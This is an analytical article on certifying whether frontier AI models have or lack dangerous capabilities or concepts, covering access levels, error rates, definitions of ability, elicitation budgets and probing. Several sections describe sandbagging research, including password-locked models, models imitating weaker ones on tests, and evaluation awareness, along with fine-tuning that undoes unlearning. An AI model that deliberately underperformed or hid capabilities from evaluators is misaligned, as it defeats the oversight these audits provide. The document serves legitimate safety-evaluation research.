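# Certifying that a frontier AI model has or lacks a concept or capability when part of its computation cannot be read

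## What an audit claims and what the auditor can see

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and auditing one means checking a claim about it independently of its developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for checks based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and recommends that they cover a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. Many of the most important claims, however, are about a single model, such as that it cannot do some dangerous thing or does not represent some idea. Much of a model's internal computation is hard to interpret, so an auditor who certifies such a claim is vouching for something they can only partly see.

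Take the question whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and suppose that the auditor's answer is no. The auditor may have found any of the following:

1. The model refused to help.
2. It did not refuse, but its answers to the auditor's questions were wrong.
3. Its answers were right, but novices who had them did no better in the laboratory than novices with a search engine.
4. Specialists spent weeks on clever prompts and further training and still got no useful help out of it.
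5. The relevant knowledge is nowhere in the model.

The differences between these findings matter to anyone who has to act on an audit. Someone who steals the model can train its refusals away, so a finding that the model refused gives no assurance about what a thief could do with it, while a finding that specialists could not elicit the capability even with further training gives some. Most readers of an unexplained "no" will probably take it to mean that the model does not contain the knowledge at all, which is the hardest of these findings to support.

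### What there is to see

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers. An auditor therefore usually needs to know how often a model gives a working protocol. If one in 200 answers to a prompt would work, an auditor who asks 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures.

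The model computes the probabilities through a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. The weights are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers each layer computes for a particular text, so they change with the prompt. An auditor can have an exact copy of all these numbers without knowing what they mean. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is working in ordinary language before the final answer. It is much easier to read, but it isn't guaranteed to reflect all of the computation behind the answer.

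Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort an auditor's access into three levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities of individual tokens. The auditor can use those probabilities to calculate how likely a given answer is without sampling until it appears. White-box access is full access to the model's weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to a number inside the model would alter its output). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model by training it further.

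Even black-box access varies. An auditor who tests the public product tests its safety filters along with the model, and the filters may hide what the model could do. A version without refusals or filters gives a better idea of the most the model can do. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time to study it as separate from access to the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

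In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that audits need at least black-box access. They point out that outputs are certain to come from the system under audit, that the same test still works after the developer changes the training method, and that the company can keep its secrets. They accept that black-box audits have blind spots but think that full access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce the number of dangerous capabilities that auditors miss, an effect that researchers have tried to measure by planting known properties in models. The two positions are partly compatible, because the access an audit needs depends on the claim being tested. Cen and Alur's case study is a New York City law on bias in hiring software, where the auditor wants to know how a system treats applicants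 and its outputs are direct evidence of that. When the claim is that a model cannot do something, outputs the auditor never saw could disprove it, so the case for examining the model's internals is stronger.

### The five parts of an audit claim

An audit claim that others can check specifies a property, a threshold, the inputs or methods covered, an error rate and the assumptions. The statement "this model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" specifies only the property, and does so loosely. The table adds the missing parts, using invented figures.

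| Part | The claim rewritten |
|---|---|
| Property | The model helps people without laboratory training to complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure |
| Threshold | It raises their completion rate by at least 10 percentage points over people who have only a search engine |
| Inputs or methods covered | One named version of the model, with refusals removed; participants may ask anything for eight weeks; no further training on biology |
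| Error rate | If the model does reach the threshold, the audit has at most a 5% chance of certifying that it does not |
| Assumptions | The participants resemble the people of concern; the model would help no more with the real procedure than with the stand-in; it did not hold back during the test |

The rewritten claim is longer and weaker than the original, but a critic can now argue with its specifics. The critic might say that eight weeks may be too short, or that a determined group might fine-tune the model on biology papers, which is outside the elicitation budget (the methods and effort the auditor may use to bring out a capability). Claims about what a model represents can take the same form. The property might be that the model's activations differ between tests and real use, and the threshold would be how reliably they differ.

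Claims of this kind can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to come with explicit assumptions and conditions of validity, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

Published findings can leave some of the parts unspecified. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release and judged it "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks. The property and the threshold are reasonably clear. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task, along with background information on earlier models. The only indication of the error rate is the word "likely", which could mean 70% or 95%. METR did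 call the evaluation preliminary.

### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. Each such success, once someone has checked it, shows that the model can do that task under those conditions, even if it later fails. The failures are much weaker evidence of what the model cannot do. METR could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities and wrote that it would need to develop more hard ones. Its conclusion of "likely unable" relied on the trend among earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

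A presence claim means that some prompt or method within the elicitation budget brings out the capability at the threshold, and an absence claim means that none does. The auditor cannot try them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different 100-token prompts, and fine-tuning adds more possibilities. An absence claim therefore always covers some prompts and methods that nobody tried, so it needs an argument for extending the auditor's results to them.

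The asymmetry has limits. If the threshold is a success rate, one success does not show that the model meets it, since a model that succeeds once may succeed less than a tenth of the time. An apparent success can also be false, because a protocol that looks right on paper can fail in the lab, or the test question and its answer may have been in the training data. Auditors can overestimate dangerous capabilities as well as miss them, and Charnock and colleagues expect more time and context to reduce both errors.

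### The audit as a hypothesis test

When evidence can support a claim but not prove it, statisticians typically choose a default statement, the null hypothesis, and reject it only if the data would be improbable were it true. Cen and Alur frame an audit this way and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof.

A certificate that a model lacks a dangerous capability is worth having only if the auditor starts by presuming that the model has it. Finding nothing is then not enough to overturn the presumption; the tests must also have been strong enough that they would probably have detected the capability. If the auditor instead presumes that the model is harmless, a short, careless audit that finds nothing leaves that presumption in place, and the developer benefits from the auditor's lack of effort.

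The test can make two kinds of error. False assurance is certifying that a capability is absent when it is present, and a false alarm is withholding the certificate from a model that lacks the capability. Evaluators usually call false assurance a "false negative" because the audit missed something, but a statistician whose null hypothesis is that the model has the capability would call it a "false positive". The plainer names avoid this ambiguity.

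Suppose the threshold is success on 20% of some class of tasks. The auditor draws *n* tasks at random and certifies absence if the model solves at most *c* of them. A model with a true success rate *p* gets the certificate with probability equal to the sum, for *i* from 0 to *c*, of C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks out of *n*. The table compares a model exactly at the threshold, which should not get the certificate, with one that should get it because its success rate is 10%.

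| Tasks drawn | Certify if the model solves at most | False assurance (true rate 20%) | False alarm (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.8% | 38% |
| 50 | 3 | 0.6% | 75% |
| 200 | 30 | about 4% | about 1% |

With 50 tasks, a stricter rule reduces false assurance but causes more false alarms. Reducing both requires more evidence.

All of these figures assume that a model succeeds on the drawn tasks at the same rate as it would on the whole class outside the test. But a model that has the capability might answer exactly as a weak model would on anything that resembles a test. Whatever rule the auditor adopts, this imitator would get the certificate as often as the weak model does. With 200 tasks, both would pass about 99% of the time, so the rate of false assurance would be 99% instead of 4%. Drawing more tasks of the same kind would not help, because the two error rates for such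 a pair of models always add up to one, as they would if the auditor tossed a coin.

An error rate therefore holds only for the set of models the auditor considers possible. To exclude the imitator, the auditor might argue that nothing in training would have produced it, look for signs of it in the activations, or fine-tune the model to try to break the imitation, but each approach needs its own evidence.

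METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it thought that evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents, which is evidence that no auditor has before a release.

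### Who audits frontier models now

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. That autumn, two of the companies began to bring outside evaluators inside.

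Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

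METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other AI developers move faster. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anyone who relies on the audit claim in the public version must therefore also assume that METR interpreted the withheld evidence correctly. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

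OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages describing their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by sampling versions of the model saved during the run and reading transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish what it learns.

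OpenAI's outside assessors have less access than its employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI, and can read raw chains of thought. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models,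 so any public certification from this pilot can cover only released models.

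## What it means for a model to have or lack a capability

Whatever access an assessor has, they need to define "cannot" for a claim that a model cannot do something to be clear. A model that fails at a task may still be able to do it, just as a pianist who is asleep still has the ability to play. One old philosophical account of ability, the conditional analysis, is that a person can do something exactly when they would do it if they tried.

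Harding and Sharadin adapt this answer to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They say a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (the prompt, the sampling method and anything else an evaluator can vary around the model) under which, reliably across the relevant questions, the model's output succeeds at X if aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

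Harding and Sharadin think that most evaluators already use a simpler definition without the "if", on which a model can do X when there are conditions in which it reliably does X. They object that even reliable success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add. They also cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on benchmarks testing whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by accepting conclusions that shared many words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers tested it on examples where that shortcut gives the wrong answer.

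### Trying, reliability and the same model

A model can try to do X, in this sense, without having a will or an intention. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part behavioural test. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding 23 and 34 gives a different answer when 24 replaces 23, and the same answer when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model following the instruction to say 57 fails the first part, because it still says 57 when 24 replaces 23.

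The evaluator then discards the outputs that are not attempts and counts successes among the rest. The fewer attempts are left, the weaker the conclusion. If the model refused every time, no attempts are left, so even a thousand refusals are no evidence that it would have failed if it had tried.

The word "reliably" rules out success by luck. A program that picks every token at random has some chance of printing a correct proof, but it would be odd to say it can prove theorems. Harding and Sharadin don't fix a success rate, because the right one depends on the capability, and for some harmful outputs a single success may be a concern. An auditor has to choose the rate that serves as the threshold in the audit claim.

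Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat prompts, content filters and outside tools as background conditions. They describe this choice as largely a convention, but it affects what an audit shows. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is available only to organisations that apply for access. On Harding and Sharadin's convention, the two have exactly the same capabilities. An audit of Fable with its safeguards running shows only what the public can get out of it.

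Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so strictly it produces a different model. Harding and Sharadin nevertheless accept that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

### Masked abilities and models that cannot try

Philosophers have found counterexamples to the conditional analysis, and two kinds matter for audits, one of which is the masked ability. A person who can break vases can't break one thickly wrapped in bubble wrap, but they still have the general ability. Harding and Sharadin treat a perfect content filter the same way. The model keeps its general ability to produce the harmful output, while the model and filter together lack it. Both statements are true, so a certificate will mislead people if it doesn't specify whether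 it covers the model alone or the model with its filter.

The other kind, which goes back to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer, concerns someone who would succeed if they tried but is unable to try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the definition implies that it has the ability. Yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin admit that this is a problem and aren't sure the conditional is definitely true or false in such a case.

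Mandelkern and colleagues propose a revised account of ability, on which a person can do X if there is some action available to them such that they would do X if they tried that action. On this account, a nervous dancer who flails when trying to dance may still be able to dance, because she might dance well when trying only to follow the music. For a language model, an action is available to the degree that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to it. The account seems reasonable, but it makes ability depend on probabilities that a new prompt or a little training can change, so an auditor who adopts it still has to decide which prompts and how much training to allow.

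The counterexamples also help separate capability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. Let *t* be the probability that a model tries to do X and *s* the probability that it succeeds when it tries. If it never succeeds without trying, its observed success rate is *t* × *s*.

| | Tries (*t*) | Succeeds when it tries (*s*) | Observed success | Success if it always tried |
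|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |

A test that only counts successes cannot distinguish these two models, although A is far more dangerous if someone can get it to try. Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, mostly lowers *t* for harmful requests and leaves *s* unchanged. Asking a model to reason step by step raises *s*.

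### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that deliberately does worse than it could is sandbagging. The conditional analysis correctly implies that such a model still has the capability, because its wrong answers were not attempts. But sandbagging is harder to recognise from outside. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to study this problem, using models trained to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers could use the password to prove that the ability was still there, and then test whether it could be recovered without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it.

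Under the definition, a model that performs a task only after receiving a password has the capability, because the password is a background condition. The password must not help with the task, however, because if it could contain the solution, every model would count as capable of every task.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made that proviso a rule of a contest at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were underperforming, and on which tests. There were two:

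- Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights), imitated one with 8 billion on a broad range of tasks unless the prompt began with a string of reserved symbols.
- Oak did the same only on cybersecurity challenges. Its password was the layout of the tool descriptions in the prompt: with two-space indentation it performed fully, and with the usual four spaces it did not.

The other three were harmless. The red team had given two of them distracting habits, such as using many double negatives or switching languages mid-answer. The third, Yew, was the small model itself with extra layers that do nothing, added to make it look like a larger model.

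In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes (small classifiers trained to detect a concept in the activations), but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It suspected Oak, but was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where it was performing normally, than on the cybersecurity challenges.

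One of Cedar's mistakes shows why the blue team found sandbagging hard to detect. Cedar was asked to count the musical instruments in a list that also included a couch and some chairs. With the password, it gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar counted five trombones as one and answered 8, while the small model it was imitating answered 6. Cedar's wrong answer looks like an honest attempt by a weak model. It would probably also pass Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, since a good imitation changes its answer when the question changes but not when only the wording does. Harding and Sharadin accept that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish abilities that produce identical behaviour, and suggest that the evaluator may have to look inside the model. The blue team's deception probes gave a correct signal on one sandbagger, but they also fired on harmless double negatives,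 and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. Training on a single demonstration sharply raised Cedar's scores, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But it ran out of time to train any model on the cybersecurity challenges, and it abandoned its correct suspicion of Oak. The final score was two out of five. The researchers later found that training on one correct demonstration of the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model.

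The same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. This matters a great deal for accusations of sandbagging, but much less for claims that a model lacks a capability. If one demonstration takes a model past the threshold, the auditor should withhold the certificate, whether the model was hiding the ability or had merely misunderstood the test format.

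It is unclear how far these encouraging results on training generalize. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. They tested only one blue team on ten models, counting those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. The method also requires correct demonstrations. The blue team got them from a stronger model, which isn't possible when auditing the world's strongest model. An auditor in that position may still be able to use reinforcement learning, which Greenblatt and colleagues found often worked when they could score answers but had no demonstrations.

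### The elicitation budget

The conditional analysis requires only that *some* suitable conditions exist, and an auditor cannot search all of them. For certain hidden triggers there are even proofs, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that no practical search would find them. The usable version of the definition replaces "some conditions" with a list of methods that the auditor commits to in advance, the elicitation budget *E*. For each method *e* in the budget, let *S*(*e*) be the model's score on fresh test questions after the auditor has applied that method, and let *T* be the threshold. Then:

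- **Presence:** *S*(*e*) ≥ *T* for at least one *e* in *E*.
- **Absence:** *S*(*e*) < *T* for every *e* in *E*.

The definition no longer contains the word "try". The methods in *E* are meant to get the model to try, and requiring fresh questions guards against memorised answers. The auditor must also exclude any method that gives the model the solution.

A capability is absent if the highest score any method in *E* achieves is below *T*. Adding methods to *E* can raise that score but never lower it, so increasing the budget can change the verdict from absent to present but never the reverse. A certificate of absence for a large budget therefore also covers every smaller budget contained in it.

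For Oak, for example, we can set the threshold at 10 percentage points above its ordinary score on the cybersecurity challenges, which is the gap the contest's rules required of a sandbagger.

| Elicitation budget | What happened to Oak | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Run the challenges as supplied | Ordinary score | Absent |
| Also try better prompts | 8 points higher | Absent |
| Also train it on other tasks, or against refusing | The underperformance remained | Absent |
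| Also train it on one correct demonstration of a challenge | Full performance | Present |

Every row starts from the same weights. The table also shows how much the finding can depend on the threshold. There were 78 challenges, so 8 points is about six of them. An auditor who had set the threshold at 7 points would have found the capability with prompts alone.

The table has no natural stopping point. With enough data and computing power, a developer could probably train almost any large model to do almost anything that other models can do. The claim that a model would still lack a capability after unlimited training is therefore nearly always false, for reasons that have little to do with the model being audited.

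If a model trained on ten worked answers can then solve problems quite unlike those ten, most of the ability must have been there already, because ten answers can't hold much chemistry or programming. This is true even though Harding and Sharadin's convention counts the trained version as a new model. If the model needs a hundred million words of specialist text, the training may well have taught it the ability from scratch. I don't expect anyone to find a sharp line between these cases, but an auditor doesn't need one. The auditor can set the training budget according to what the people of concern can do. Users of the public product can only write prompts, but someone who steals the weights can also train the model.

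In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested models whose makers had tried to make them "unlearn" harmful knowledge after training. They used eleven attacks, five through prompts and six that altered the activations or weights. Fine-tuning undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a small update to the weights. A claim that such a model lacks a capability may therefore be true if testers can only prompt the model, but false if they can also train it for an hour.

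In the same experiments, the success of tampering gave a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks would do, including attacks held back from the comparison. So if tampering fails to bring out a capability, prompts that nobody has tried probably won't bring it out either, although this pattern comes from the models tested so far and may not hold for others.

Leaving the knowledge out from the start seems to work much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, where a search tool would put it. Adding web search to the budget may therefore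 give a model a capability that thousands of steps of further training did not.

### Knowledge without the capability

The filtered models lacked the facts but could use them when given them. Another model might hold every fact a task needs but never combine them. If it tries the task and fails in every condition the budget allows, it lacks the capability, even if it does well on a quiz about those facts. A user who already knows how the facts fit together might still get a working result by asking for them one at a time. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and an audit for dangerous capabilities should usually assess what a person can do with the model.

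Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, partly fit this pattern. According to the system card Anthropic published with the model, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge on which experts average 0.221. Yet when Anthropic's science fellows used a version without safety training to plan a hypothetical attack, graders rated the plans only marginally feasible. Specialists who worked with the model produced scenarios that they rated largely feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while the others carried them forward. Users' expertise is therefore part of the elicitation effort, and an audit that tests the model only with novices, or only with specialists, covers only that group.

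### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 and, in November, on Mythos 5.2.

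In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence for the November judgement. Sixteen participants used the model on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 16 others used it on one about rare earths. Thirteen people in the first group and 14 in the second thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

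The table below restates the judgement as an audit claim. The threshold comes from the Mythos 5.1 card, and the methods are the exercises Mowshowitz quotes, which were only part of the testing.

| Part | The claim about Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Property | The model cannot stand in for scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons |
| Threshold | It would count as standing in for them if a well-resourced team could use it to get from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |
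| Inputs or methods covered | People working with the model on a bacteriophage scenario and a rare-earth scenario, with a 16-hour limit |
| Error rate | Unknown |
| Assumptions | Sixteen hours gives a fair idea of what a team could do in months; the scenarios resemble the real work; the model did not hold back; nobody finds a much better way to use it |

The error rate is the biggest gap. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to know how often its exercises miss a model that is above the threshold, and it has no such model to test. It could instead check whether the exercises can detect human expertise. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, two teams included specialists in the field and three did not, and the graders could not reliably distinguish the specialist teams' work from the others'. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, took this to mean that the model had largely made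 up for the other teams' lack of specialists. But all five teams used the model, so the same result would be expected if the exercise were too insensitive to detect expertise at all.

The assumptions can also be challenged. Teams testing Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems that stemmed more from particular products and tools than from the model's ability, so the model might have performed better with a better set-up. It is harder to rule out that a model is holding back. Anthropic found that the version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company did not think this affected its conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

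Much therefore depends on the judgement of the people who run and grade the exercises. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the earlier verdict also depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human participants. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies commit in advance to the margins that would trigger extra precautions, which would leave them less room for motivated reasoning after seeing the results.

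Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have crossed that threshold. But Mowshowitz wants to know what higher number would have triggered it, and isn't convinced that the method would catch a step change in advance, because at some point "someone will figure out a way to overcome the ways these models fail". Such a discovery would enlarge the elicitation budget without changing the model's weights, so a certificate for Mythos 5.2 should lapse when it happens.

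## What it means for a model to contain or lack a concept

Some audit claims concern what a model represents. For example, an auditor might want to certify that a model has no concept of being tested, because a model that cannot tell tests from real use cannot deliberately behave better during tests. But "has a concept" can mean several things, and a model may satisfy some of these meanings but not others.

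Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set conditions for crediting a model with beliefs, one of which is that the representation stays the same across subject areas. Adding these four conditions one at a time gives four definitions of containing a concept, each stricter than the one before.

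| Definition | What has to be true | Example: the concept "this is a test" |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Someone can work out from the activations whether the concept applies | A classifier separates activations on test prompts from activations on real ones |
| Used | The model's output also depends on that information | Altering the information changes how the model behaves |
| Can be wrong | The model can also misapply the concept, and this explains some of its mistakes | The model takes a real request for a test and acts accordingly |
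| Used across contexts | The same representation also does this work in many subject areas | One pattern marks tests in chemistry, coding and customer service |

The definitions further down the table make it harder to show that a model has a concept and easier to show that it lacks one. A model that recognises chemistry tests and coding tests through two unrelated patterns lacks the concept under the last definition, yet it could still cheat on both. A certificate of absence therefore gives the most assurance when it uses the first definition.

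### Reading a concept off the activations

The usual way to decode a concept is to train a probe:

1. Collect texts and label each one according to whether the concept applies.
2. Run the model on the texts and save its activations at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from some of the saved activations.
4. Measure how well it predicts the rest.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score for the concept.

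A probe's high accuracy can come from the probe itself instead of the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this with probes that used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to assign words to 45 grammatical categories. Hewitt and Liang then gave the same probes a control task, in which each word had a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "cat" might always be category 17 and "ran" category 3. Grammar doesn't help predict random categories, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its category. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

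| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network does almost as well on nonsense labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes' slightly higher accuracy on the first layer may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

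A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents control tasks as the baseline for probing, despite earlier criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves a control task for every word it has seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes ran on a random model, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Low selectivity should probably be treated as a warning that a probe is powerful enough to learn the task itself.

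Even a simple probe can decode a concept from a layer where the model hasn't yet formed it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that has a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A linear probe on the earlier layer can predict very accurately whether the picture contains a dog's head by adding up the outputs of those detectors. Because the probe does the combining, it would be misleading to certify that the earlier layer contains the dog-head concept.

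A probe can also find the wrong concept. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model "believes" a statement. The original datasets had sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences, so the probes had learned to detect something other than truth.

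### Why absence depends on the decoder

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a probe's loss sets a lower bound on the information a layer contains about a concept but no upper bound. A yes-or-no concept that applies to half the texts carries one bit of uncertainty. If a probe's average loss on fresh texts (its cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes) is 0.3 bits, the activations must contain at least 0.7 bits of information about the concept. If the loss is one bit, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any activations.

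When a probe fails to find a concept in a model, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot read. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina. Its output contains the information needed to tell objects apart, but a linear decoder can't extract that information until the brain has processed the output further.

An absence claim about a concept therefore needs something like the elicitation budget of a capability claim. Let *D* be the class of decoders that the auditor commits to trying, *L*(*d*) the average loss of decoder *d* on fresh texts, *L*₀ the loss of the best constant guess, and *T* the threshold. Then:

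- **Presence:** *L*₀ − *L*(*d*) ≥ *T* for at least one *d* in *D*.
- **Absence:** *L*₀ − *L*(*d*) < *T* for every *d* in *D*.

As with the elicitation budget, enlarging *D* can overturn a finding of absence but not a finding of presence, and there is no natural point at which to stop enlarging it. Hewitt and Liang note that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. An auditor who wants to show presence should therefore use a simple probe, so that its success reflects the model, while an auditor who wants to show absence should use the most powerful probes available.

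### An exact test for linear probes

If *D* contains only linear probes, the auditor can compare average activations instead of training every probe. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe beats a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. For activations *X* and concept *Z*, this means E[*X* | *Z* = *i*] = E[*X*] for every value *i*.

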